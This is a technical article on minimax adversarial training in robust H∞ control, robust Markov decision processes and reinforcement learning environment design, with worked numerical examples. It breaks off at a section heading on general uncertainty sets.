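# Minimax adversarial training in robust control, robust MDPs and reinforcement learning, and why its adversaries do not guide learning

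## Policies, environments and an opponent that chooses the conditions

Minimax adversarial training prepares a controller, or an agent that learns by trial and error, for conditions its designers cannot predict. An adversary picks the worst conditions the rules permit, and the controller or agent, called the protagonist, tries to do as well as it can under them. The method is used in control engineering, in the theory of sequential decisions, and in reinforcement learning, where the adversary is often a learning agent too.

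*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a small maze game to show what can go wrong with a minimax adversary. The protagonist moves through a 13-by-13 grid but sees only a 5-by-5 patch at a time. It earns between 0.1 and 1 for reaching a goal, with more for getting there sooner, and nothing otherwise. The adversary builds the grid by placing the protagonist, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. Under the minimax rule, its reward is the negative of the protagonist's average score, so it does best when the protagonist gets nothing. An easy way to ensure that is to wall off the goal, which takes only two blocks if the goal is in a corner.

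Dennis and colleagues concluded from this that minimax adversaries in general "have no incentive to guide the learning progress of the agent", and that nothing limits how difficult their environments become, so some may have no solution at all. Their objection covers the three literatures they had just listed: control theory, including Zhou, Doyle and Glover's textbook *Robust and Optimal Control*; work on robust Markov decision processes; and adversarial reinforcement learning, such as the robot adversaries that Pinto and colleagues trained in 2017. Whether the objection is fair to all three depends on why researchers in each field wanted an adversary.

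### The protagonist's problem

The usual model of a protagonist in its environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. (Most authors write $\gamma$ for the discount factor, but $\gamma$ has another meaning in robust control.) "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

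A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_1 + \beta r_2 + \beta^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The protagonist's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. With $\beta = 0.995$, the value Dennis and colleagues used in the maze, a reward 200 steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. (Strictly, the maze is a partially observable variant of the model, because the protagonist sees only a patch of the grid.)

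Most learning agents in this literature improve by policy gradients. The agent tries actions, compares the return from each with the average return its current policy gets from the same state, and shifts probability from actions that did worse than average to those that did better. The standard name for this difference in return is the advantage (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). If every action leads to the same return, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

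### Two players and one payoff

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single number describes the outcome for both. Write $J(\pi, \nu)$ for the protagonist's expected return when it plays $\pi$ and the adversary plays $\nu$. The minimax objective is to do as well as possible in the worst case:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu)$$

Authors who maximise return sometimes say "maximin" instead. The objective is the same.

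Suppose the protagonist must commit to one of two doors, the adversary can lock one of them, and an open door pays 1. If the protagonist always goes left, the adversary locks the left door and the payoff is 0. If the adversary always locks the left door, the protagonist goes right and collects 1. No pair of fixed choices is stable. But if each side tosses a fair coin, the payoff averages ½ and neither can improve on that alone. Such a pair $(\pi^*, \nu^*)$ is a saddle point, and Ding defines it by a two-sided inequality that holds for every alternative $\pi$ and $\nu$:

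$$J(\pi, \nu^*) \le J(\pi^*, \nu^*) \le J(\pi^*, \nu)$$

The left half of the condition means that the protagonist cannot raise the expected return by changing only its own policy, and the right half means that the adversary cannot lower it by changing only its own. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a saddle point exists in finite games where both sides may randomise, and that the value of the game is the same whichever side commits first. This equality also holds in zero-sum games played over many steps, although the expected return is then no longer linear in each side's policy.

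The value of the game can still be poor for the protagonist. In the maze, a walled-off goal paired with any protagonist policy is a saddle point with value zero.

### What the adversary controls

The uncertainty set is the set of conditions from which the adversary may choose. If it has only one member, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. If it includes the walled-off maze, the best worst-case return any policy can achieve is zero. Nearly everything about a minimax method therefore depends on what kind of conditions the set contains and which ones its designer included.

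Sometimes the adversary applies forces while the protagonist acts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives torques on the joints of a walking robot and pushes on an arm handling an object as typical cases. The designer can cap these forces, and a low cap usually leaves the task possible.

In a robust Markov decision process the adversary picks the transition probabilities. Perhaps a wheel slips somewhere between 5% and 20% of the time, and the designer has no idea where in that range. The protagonist then has to plan for whichever slip rate hurts it most. *ADARL* (2025) credits the framework to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who both published in 2005. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual objective. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the uncertainty set and $J(\pi, P)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the transition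 probabilities are $P$. The protagonist then looks for the policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P)$$

The maze adversary has much more freedom, because it sets up the whole environment before the protagonist takes a step. Dennis and colleagues start from an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. Fixing them all gives one complete environment, called a level. Unsupervised environment design is their name for choosing training levels automatically in response to the protagonist's current policy.

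The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. The free parameters may change at every time step, so a sequence of torques also counts as a level. In Dennis and colleagues' experiment with a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary observed only the time step, not the robot's movements, so its torques were much closer to an obstacle course prepared in advance than to an opponent's replies.

### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

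Decision theorists say that a designer who knows which levels are possible, but has no probabilities for them, faces a decision under ignorance. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared the main rules for such decisions by the axioms they satisfy, and Dennis and colleagues used Milnor's terminology to classify training methods.

Laplace's rule, the principle of insufficient reason, gives every possibility equal weight and picks the policy with the best average. Its counterpart in training is domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Wald's rule, which is the minimax objective, picks the policy whose worst outcome is best. Savage proposed a different rule in a review of Wald's book. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts the complaint behind it, that considering only worst cases is too pessimistic. Savage's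 rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the policy's actual return.

The table applies the three rules to an invented maze problem, adapted from two examples in the appendix of the paper by Dennis and colleagues. An agent that moves about without reaching the goal loses 10 points.

| Policy | Open room | Scattered blocks | Corridors | Goal walled off | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
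|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Search patiently | 70 | 70 | 70 | −10 | 50 | −10 | 30 |
| Head straight for the goal | 100 | 100 | 20 | −10 | 52.5 | −10 | 50 |

Each rule selects a different policy. With equal weights, the best policy is to head straight for the goal, which does very well on two levels and badly in corridors. Savage's rule selects the patient search. Wald's rule selects staying put, because this saves 10 points on a level where no policy can reach the goal.

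If moving is free, the last column becomes all zeros and that level is unsolvable in the strict sense: no policy can earn more than the lowest possible return. All three policies then have a worst case of zero. As *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out, the minimax rule is indifferent between options with the same worst case, so it can no longer tell a competent navigator from one that never moves. (A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by the second-worst outcome, and would choose the patient search.)

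Wald's rule chooses staying put, which looks absurd, but the other rules have failings too. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, lists axioms that a sensible rule might be expected to obey, two of which are easy to test on the table. One axiom holds that adding the same bonus to every policy's result on a given level should not change the choice. Wald's rule violates this axiom, because adding 100 to every entry in the last column switches its choice from staying put to the patient search, even though no policy has improved relative to any other.

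Savage's rule passes that test but fails another, which requires that a new option not reverse the ranking of the old ones unless the new option is the best. Adding a sprinter that scores 130 in the open room, 0 on the next two levels and −10 on the last raises the largest regret of the patient search to 60. The rule then prefers heading straight for the goal, although it rejects the sprinter. Regret always depends on which other options are in the comparison, and this matters a good deal when a second learning agent has to stand in for "the best achievable".

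Equal weights depend on an arbitrary choice of how to divide up the possibilities. If corridors count as two levels instead of one, the patient search wins, 54 to 46. This is a practical problem in domain randomization, because the choice of parameters determines which structures a random draw can produce.

Dennis and colleagues show that, under two conditions, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. Such a policy must exist, and outcomes must divide into clear successes and clear failures, with a gap between the two classes wider than the spread within either. The policy's regret is then always smaller than the gap, while any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap. Wald's rule does not guarantee success on every solvable level, as the table shows. Neither do equal weights, and in the paper's second example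 no other weights do either. One policy there scores 75 on all five levels, and five rivals each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which differs for each rival. Whatever probabilities the designer assigns to the levels, the rivals' expected scores average 80, so at least one rival has a higher expected score than the policy that never fails.

They also proved that the link between decision rules and training methods is general. Suppose that, in a finite problem, a ranking of policies never places one policy above another whose worst outcome is better than the first policy's best, and treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal. Then some way of choosing levels in response to the policy reproduces that ranking. In this sense, choosing training levels amounts to choosing a decision rule. But the theorem concerns only which policy ranks highest once all of them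 have been evaluated, not how a learner that starts with random moves would find it.

### Guaranteeing and teaching

An adversary can have two quite different jobs, and the word "adversary" hides the difference.

An adversary can help to guarantee a level of performance. If a policy earns at least 40 against the worst member of the uncertainty set, it earns at least 40 against every member. An adversary used for this purpose should find the worst case, however severe. Even finding an impossible condition is useful, because it shows that no useful guarantee exists for this set and that the designer must shrink the set or change the machine. The guarantee holds only if the worst case has actually been found. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, robust Q-learning, which works from an explicit uncertainty set, gives exact minimax guarantees on problems small enough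 to tabulate. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains an adversary instead, provides no formal guarantee.

The adversary can instead supply useful training tasks. Success then depends on what the protagonist can do afterwards, preferably on levels it has never seen, and a task that nobody can solve wastes time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025) describes the environment designer in this role as a teacher. It plays the adversary's part in the game but aims to improve the student. By contrast, *PAIRED*, a post on Google's research blog (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), says that the minimax adversary in the maze "has succeeded in its task" and yet "provides no opportunity for the agent to learn".

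Recent work on environment design assumes that the adversary's job is to teach the student. *DiscoGen* (2026) still describes the field as a game between an adversary that proposes tasks and a student that solves them, but it lists regret, learnability and similar scores as the adversary's objectives, not the student's failure. Unsolvable levels remain a problem, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) guards against them by giving a score of zero to any level that has never been solved.

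Given this distinction, the objection applies more strongly in some settings than in others. In classical robust control and robust Markov decision processes, the designer typically computes a policy from a model. There is no learner to guide, so it does no harm that the adversary has no incentive to guide one. The point about unsolvable conditions still applies, but in these settings it is a warning about how to choose the uncertainty set.

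Adversarial reinforcement learning comes much closer to using an adversary to guide learning. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes its learned adversaries as "disturbance generators or hard-example miners", which nearly names both roles, opposing the learner and guiding it. It adds that they often make training unstable and produce only narrow robustness. In these methods, the protagonist learns from whatever conditions the adversary gives it, but the adversary is rewarded when the protagonist fails.

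## Robust control: a disturbance that pays for its own energy

Control engineers used minimax adversaries decades before anyone trained one. Their adversary is usually a disturbance, such as wind on an aircraft or a changing load on a motor.

### From frequencies to a game

The usual optimisation methods of the 1960s and 1970s treated the disturbance as either random with known statistics or a signal with one known spectrum, and minimised its effect. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, objected that in many practical problems the engineer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for instance, the disturbance may be any of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz. Zames looked for the feedback that makes a system least sensitive to the whole set.

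*Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (Kwakernaak, 1993) explains how this became a worst-case problem. If a steady sine wave disturbs a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller than the original. The H∞ norm ("H-infinity") is the largest amplification over all frequencies. If a signal's energy is defined as the sum of its squares over time, the square of the H∞ norm is also the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, over all disturbances. Lowering the peak on a frequency plot therefore protects against the worst disturbance of a given energy. Kwakernaak remarks that this suggests a game between a designer, who picks the controller, and nature, which picks the disturbance.

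The game was an older idea; *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) traces minimax controllers back to work by Dorato and Drenick in the 1960s. But Zames's version was stated in terms of frequencies, which made it hard to solve. *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) gave a much simpler method that works directly with the system's equations of motion. For a chosen number γ, a controller that keeps the norm below γ exists exactly when two Riccati equations have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the solutions' product is below γ². A Riccati equation is a quadratic matrix equation whose solution, in control, gives the best achievable future cost from each state. One of the two equations deals with control, and the other with estimating the state from imperfect measurements.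 A controller that sees the state directly needs only the first, and everything below assumes such a controller.

Game theory also leads to the same equations. *Discrete time H∞ control* (1989) derived its controllers from linear-quadratic difference games, and Başar and Bernhard based their book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (second edition, 1995) on this approach.

### Pricing the disturbance

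*hinf optimal control dynamic games* (2018), a blog post, works through Başar and Bernhard's derivation for a system that moves in discrete steps:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

The state is $x_t$, the control is $u_t$ and the disturbance is $w_t$. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, and $B$ describes how the control acts on it. The cost of each step, $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, penalises the state's deviation from zero, weighted by $Q$, and control effort, weighted by $R$. Control engineers minimise a cost, whereas reinforcement learners maximise a return, so here the protagonist minimises the objective and the adversary maximises it.

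The obvious way to restrain the adversary is a budget, say a total disturbance energy of at most 1. Başar and Bernhard first solve a related game that is easier. They remove the budget and charge the adversary γ² for each unit of energy it uses:

$$\min_u \max_w \; x_T^\top Q_f x_T + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t - \gamma^2 \|w_t\|^2 \right)$$

The solution works backwards from the last step. Suppose that the game from step $t+1$ onwards is worth $x^\top P_{t+1} x$ when it starts in state $x$. One step earlier, both players solve a quadratic problem, and the value is again quadratic, with

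$$P_t = Q + A^\top P_{t+1} \Lambda_t^{-1} A, \qquad \Lambda_t = I + (B R^{-1} B^\top - \gamma^{-2} I) P_{t+1}$$

and $P_T = Q_f$ at the end. This is the Riccati recursion. It also yields both saddle-point strategies, each of which is just a matrix times the current state:

$$u_t = -R^{-1} B^\top P_{t+1} \Lambda_t^{-1} A x_t, \qquad w_t = \gamma^{-2} P_{t+1} \Lambda_t^{-1} A x_t$$

All of this requires $\gamma^2 I - P_{t+1}$ to be positive definite at every step. With a single state variable, the terms in $w^2$ add up to $(P_{t+1} - \gamma^2) w^2$. If $\gamma^2$ is above $P_{t+1}$, the penalty on a large disturbance exceeds the adversary's gain from the damage, so the best disturbance is finite. If $\gamma^2$ is below $P_{t+1}$, the adversary can keep gaining by making the disturbance larger, so there is no best one.

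If the system starts at zero, the value of the game is zero. The adversary's saddle-point strategy is its best reply to the controller, so no disturbance can give it a payoff above zero. That payoff is the controller's cost minus γ² times the disturbance energy, so the cost is guaranteed to be at most γ² times the energy for every disturbance, including ones nobody anticipated. The number γ is called the attenuation level.

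A designer wants the smallest γ for which this works. There is usually no formula for it, so engineers pick a value, check the condition, and narrow the range by bisection, as *Competitive Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2021) describes. At the smallest γ, the game with the energy penalty and the original problem with an energy limit coincide, according to *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022).

### A worked example

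Take one state variable, say a boat's distance from its intended course, which changes only when the control or the disturbance moves it:

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad \text{cost per step } x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2$$

Over a long horizon the recursion settles down, and the value is $Px^2$ with a constant $P$ that satisfies

$$P = 1 + \frac{P}{1 + (1 - 1/\gamma^2) P}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 - 1}}$$

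The controller plays $u = -(P-1)x$, which pulls the boat back towards its course, and the adversary plays $w = (P-1)x/\gamma^2$, which pushes it further away.

When γ is infinite, any disturbance carries an infinite penalty, so the adversary does nothing. $P$ is 1.618, and the controller corrects 0.618 of the deviation at each step. This is the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a system with no adversary. At γ² = 3, $P$ rises to 1.823 and the controller corrects 0.823 of the deviation. The adversary now pushes outwards by 0.274 of the deviation, so 0.451 of it remains after one step. With the same controller and no disturbance, 0.177 would remain.

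As γ² falls towards 2, $P$ rises towards 2 and the gain towards 1. At γ² = 2 the penalty on the disturbance's energy equals the damage that energy does, so a finite solution needs γ² above 2. The formula still returns a finite $P$ below this limit. At γ² = 1.5, for example, it gives 2.303, which is not valid because it exceeds γ².

The recursion runs backward from $P = 1$ at the final step, and the adversary has a finite best push only while $P$ stays below γ². With γ² = 1.5, one step back gives $P = 1.75$, so the adversary has a finite best push in a game of one step but not in a game of two. With γ² = 1.9, the sequence is 1, 1.679, 1.935, so a finite best push exists in a game of two steps but not in a game of three. With γ² = 3, the sequence is 1, 1.6, 1.774, 1.813 and converges to 1.823, so a finite best push exists in a game of any length.

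The limit also depends on whether the controller observes the current disturbance before it acts or only the earlier ones, a distinction Goel and Hassibi draw. The boat's controller observes only the earlier ones. If it observed the current push first, it could set $u = -(x + w)$, which would keep the boat exactly on course with a penalty of only $w^2$ per step. The limit on γ² would then drop from 2 to 1. It couldn't go lower, because holding off a steady push takes an equally strong steady correction.

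Setting γ below the limit is the control counterpart of an unsolvable task. The adversary can make the net cost arbitrarily large against any controller, so all controllers have the same infinite worst-case cost, much as all maze policies score zero once the adversary has walled off the goal. But the boat is no harder to steer than before, and $u = -x$ still brings it back in one step. Only the guarantee set by γ is impossible to meet, and the designer can fix that by raising γ.

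The designer can also find out early whether any controller achieves level γ, while a learning agent has no such test for whether its maze has a solution. *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint* (2026) notes that a controller may not exist if γ is too small, and derives a lower bound for γ before anything else. For another large class of systems, *Stochastic Bounded Real Lemma and H∞ Control of Difference Systems* (2026) proves that a linear feedback controller achieving level γ exists if and only if the corresponding Riccati equation has a solution. *A Riccati Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Closed-Loop Games for Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2026) establishes a similar link between the Riccati equation and the effect of disturbances in systems with infinitely many state variables.

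### What the guarantee costs

The table compares controllers designed for four values of γ². The fourth column gives the total cost when the boat starts at $x = 1$ and nothing disturbs it. The last column gives the worst ratio of cost to disturbance energy when the boat starts on course. For a gain $k$ between 0 and 1, the total cost is $(1 + k^2)/(1 - (1-k)^2)$ and the worst ratio is $1 + 1/k^2$.

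| γ² | P | Gain k | Undisturbed cost | Worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| 10 | 1.667 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 3.250 |
| 3 | 1.823 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 2.477 |
| 2 (the limit) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Between the two extremes, worst-case amplification falls from 3.618 to 2, and the undisturbed cost rises by about 24%, from 1.618 to 2. The undisturbed cost equals the average cost per step under independent random pushes with mean zero and variance 1, so the more robust controller's average cost under those pushes is also about 24% higher.

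Lowering γ² from infinity to 10 cuts the worst case by 10% and raises the undisturbed cost by less than half a percent. The ordinary regulator minimizes the undisturbed cost, and the curve is flat at the minimum, so a small change of gain barely raises that cost. The increase is much larger near the limit, where lowering γ² from 3 to the limit adds nearly 16% to the undisturbed cost.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds of this kind for linear systems in general. For large γ, the extra cost under ordinary noise shrinks like 1/γ⁴. This extra cost tends to be small when the controls can easily move every part of the state, and large when disturbances can easily move the system even with the ordinary regulator running.

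Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise controller on a linearised model of a Boeing 747. They designed it for random noise plus a worst-case disturbance of limited average power. Under zero-mean noise alone, the controller designed for that noise performed best, and the compromise came close. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly, the compromise outperformed all three alternatives, including the pure H∞ controller. It also performed best under the mixture it was designed for, as expected.

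The drifting mean is a telling test because the cost of the boat's ordinary regulator depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. The cost is highest against a steady push in one direction, at 3.618 per unit of disturbance energy, and falls to 0.724 against pushes that alternate left and right. The controller with gain 1 cancels the whole deviation at each step, so its cost is exactly 2 per unit of energy whatever disturbance the adversary chooses, even an easy one.

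It might be fairer to compare each controller with the best result achievable against each disturbance. A controller that knew all the pushes in advance would have a loss of 1 per unit of disturbance energy against the steady push and 0.2 against the alternating one. The ordinary regulator's loss is never more than 3.618 times the best possible, while the minimax controller's loss is 10 times the best possible against alternating pushes. Judging controllers by regret instead of the worst case can reverse their ranking, as it does here.

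Goel and Hassibi designed controllers for this standard by minimising the worst-case ratio of the controller's cost to that of a clairvoyant controller, which is a multiplicative version of regret. Their method constructs an artificial system of twice the dimension and solves an ordinary H∞ problem for it. On a linearised Boeing 747 model, the resulting controller's cost is at most 1.77 times that of the clairvoyant one. The mathematics of the minimax adversary can therefore also be used for a regret objective, at least in linear systems with a known model.

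The higher gain also protects against small errors in the model. Suppose the boat really moves as $x' = (1 + \delta)x + u$. The error $\delta x$ enters the equation where the disturbance would, so a controller that limits the effect of disturbances also tolerates some error in its model. With a gain $k$ up to 1, the boat returns to its course for any $\delta$ smaller than $k$ in size. If $\delta$ is 0.7, the deviation grows by about 8% a step under the ordinary regulator and shrinks by 30% under gain 1. Kwakernaak derives the general result from the small gain theorem, by which a feedback loop stays stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1.

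Kwakernaak also warns against taking this too far. An error bound wide enough to cover the real uncertainty often includes many errors that could never occur, and the controller must guard against all of them. And if a plant is stable on its own and under every expected error, the most robust choice is to switch the controller off. This is similar to the maze agent that stays put. Engineers avoid this outcome by including performance as well as stability in the objective.

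When the game penalizes the adversary's energy instead of capping it, the adversary's push grows in proportion to the deviation, which an adversary with a fixed energy budget cannot sustain when the deviation is large. Mannini and colleagues solved the boat problem over two steps with a budget of 1 and a final weight of 2. Gain 1 is optimal only if the boat starts within √3 of its course. Farther out, the best gain is lower and approaches that of the ordinary regulator. So even a linear system needs a nonlinear controller if the energy limit is hard and the system may start far from zero.

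### A controller with nothing to learn

Goel and Hassibi assume that the designer knows the matrices of the system and the cost in advance, so the disturbance is the only unknown. The recursion then yields the controller directly, with no trial runs and no early stage at which the controller is too weak to cope. The adversary appears only in the algebra. Mannini and colleagues make the same point about what happens afterwards: once the controller is running, nobody is playing a game, and the controller simply applies its rule to whatever disturbance comes along. (One can also learn a controller for such a game by policy gradients, as *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) does for a quadrotor, and then the adversary does affect what the learner experiences.)

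When the controller is computed rather than learned, it does no harm that the adversary has no incentive to guide learning, and a high enough penalty on the adversary's energy keeps it from making conditions arbitrarily hard. As applied to control, the objection also rests on rather loose citations. Dennis and colleagues cite three works for minimax training in control, but only Zhou, Doyle and Glover's textbook is about robust control. The other two, Åström's 1983 survey and Slotine and Li's 1987 paper on robot arms, are about adaptive control. According to IEEE's *Robust Control*, the engineer in robust control bounds the uncertainty at design time and the controller then stays fixed, whereas an adaptive controller updates its parameters as it runs. Slotine and Li's controller, for example, estimates the unknown properties of the arm and its load while the arm is moving. It learns, in a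 sense, from ordinary operation, without an adversary choosing the load.

The two traditions meet in minimax adaptive control, where the controller faces an adversarial disturbance and also has to work out which of several models describes its system. *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023) shows that the problem reduces to standard H∞ control once the model is known. Until then, the controller has to learn which model is correct while the adversary chooses the disturbances. The objection that the adversary does not guide learning therefore applies more strongly here than to what Zames or Başar and Bernhard set out to do.

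## Robust Markov decision processes: worst-case transition probabilities

In the boat problem, the designer knows exactly how the boat moves, and only the pushes are unknown. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are unknown, and the adversary picks them from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$.

Satia and Lave studied this problem in 1973, according to Goyal and Grand-Clement's *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). Bagnell, Ng and Schneider's *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2001) treated planning as a game against nature and connected it with H∞ control. In 2005 Iyengar, and also Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve the problem efficiently if the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended this in 2013 to a larger class of sets of transition probabilities, and proved that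 the problem is intractable for arbitrary sets.

### A safe mode and a risky one

Suppose a machine has two modes and the discount factor β is 0.9. The safe mode pays 1 per step forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The risky mode pays 2 per step, but after each step the machine fails with probability $f$ and never earns anything again. If the operator always uses the risky mode, its value $V$ satisfies

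$$V = 2 + 0.9(1-f)V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{2}{0.1 + 0.9f}$$

This gives 13.79 at $f = 0.05$ and 7.14 at $f = 0.2$. The two modes are equally good at $f = 1/9$.

If the operator knows only a range for $f$, the worst case is the top of the range. The robust choice is therefore the risky mode if the upper bound is below 1/9 and the safe mode if it is above, whatever the lower bound. With a range from 0 to 0.12, the robust choice is the safe mode, although the risky mode is worth 20 at $f = 0$ and 9.62 at $f = 0.12$. The operator gives up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 0.38. Under Savage's regret rule, the operator would choose the risky mode here.

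### The robust Bellman equation

With many states there are far too many policies to compare one by one. The usual way round this is to work out a value for each state. Let $v(s)$ be the best return the protagonist can guarantee from state $s$. One step later the process is in some state $s'$, and the same problem starts again with value $v(s')$. Both players then only have to think about a single step:

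$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \beta v(s')\bigr]$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. Without the minimum, it is the ordinary Bellman equation for a known model. The derivation assumes, without justification, that the adversary can pick the worst probabilities in each state regardless of what it picks in other states. Whether it can depends on the shape of $\mathcal{P}$.

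The equation defines $v$ in terms of itself, so it might have no solution or several. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, rules out both by showing that the right-hand side, written $Tv$, is a contraction. Take two guesses $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state. Fix a policy and a set of transition probabilities. The rewards are the same for both guesses and the probabilities add up to 1, so the two one-step totals differ by at most $\beta d$. This holds for every choice the adversary could make, so the two minima also differ by at most $\beta d$. By the same reasoning, so do the two maxima over policies. Therefore

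$$\max_s |Tv(s) - Tw(s)| \le \beta \max_s |v(s) - w(s)|$$

Two different solutions can't exist, because $T$ would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Applying $T$ repeatedly converges to the solution from any starting guess, and if β = 0.9, the error shrinks by at least 10% each time. Bounded rewards and discounting keep every value finite, so nothing here corresponds to setting γ too low in the boat problem.

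### One step of robust value iteration

Robust value iteration is this repeated application of $T$. For the machine, suppose $f$ lies between 0.05 and 0.2. A failed machine is worth 0, so only the working state needs an estimate $v$. One step compares

$$\text{safe: } 1 + 0.9v \qquad\qquad \text{risky: } 2 + 0.9(1 - 0.2)v = 2 + 0.72v$$

and keeps the larger number. Starting from 0, the estimates are 2, 3.44, 4.48, 5.22 and 5.76, and the risky mode wins every time. At the sixth step the safe mode gives 6.18 and the risky one 6.15. The choice switches and never switches back, and the estimate climbs towards 10. The early preference for risk is not an error. After five steps the estimate covers a future of only five steps, and a machine with so little future left has little to lose by failing.

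In practice, people stop iterating when the estimates hardly change. If a step changes no state's estimate by more than $\varepsilon(1-\beta)$, then every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, by Grand-Clément's bound.

The only extra work in a robust problem is computing the inner minimum, and for some sets it has a formula. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses sets that contain every model within some distance of a best guess. A robust update is then an ordinary update minus a penalty that grows with the set's radius and the spread of the next states' values. If distance means the total absolute change in the probabilities, an adversary with radius ρ can move ρ/2 of probability from the best next state to the worst, which lowers the protagonist's value by $\beta\rho(v_{\max} - v_{\min})/2$. For the machine,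 a best guess of $f = 0.05$ and a radius of 0.3 give a penalty of $0.135v$, which equals the effect of raising $f$ to 0.2.

With this formula, a robust update takes about as long as an ordinary one. For convex sets without such a formula, the standard bounds on running time are higher by a factor of at least the square of the number of states. But the formula allows negative probabilities, so the adversary may be able to choose impossible models, and the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary.

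### What the adversary may choose separately

The derivation is complete if the set is rectangular. A set is state-action rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state-action pair without affecting its options for any other pair. It is state-rectangular if the adversary can choose them for each state without affecting its options for other states, though the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

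The difference matters when the protagonist would like to randomise. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent is in a room with two doors and tries one at each step. Getting out through the left door is worth 1 and through the right door 2, and β is ½. The left door opens with probability $p$ and the right door with probability $1-p$, and the adversary can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. An agent that always tries the same door never gets out, because the adversary keeps that door shut. But an agent that tries the left door with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, has a value of 0.85 whatever $p$ is.

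This set is state-rectangular, since shutting one door opens the other. Make it state-action rectangular, and the adversary can shut both doors. The value drops to zero and randomising no longer helps. In general, the worst probabilities for an action in a state-action rectangular set do not depend on how often the protagonist uses it, so the equation simplifies to

$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P(\cdot \mid s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \beta v(s')\bigr]$$

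and some policy without randomness is optimal.

For state-rectangular sets, the optimal policy may have to randomise, but it needs no memory if the set is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two models in the set is also in the set. Without convexity, memory can greatly increase the guaranteed return. Suppose two roads leave a depot. One leads to a customer who pays 1 and the other to an empty lot, and both then lead back to the depot. If the set contains only two models, "the customer is on the left" and "the customer is on the right", a driver without memory can do no better than toss a coin on every trip. With β = 0.9, that guarantees an expected return of 2.37. A driver with memory can toss a coin on the first trip, see where the road leads, and take the road to the customer from then on, which guarantees 4.29.

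Making the set convex adds models in which each road leads to the customer only some of the time, including one where the chance is one half for both roads. In that model the first trip reveals nothing useful, and even a driver with a perfect memory gets only 2.37. So the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value for the convex set but too low a value for the original pair of models, because the convex set lets the adversary stop the protagonist from learning which model it is in.

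### Why general sets are hard

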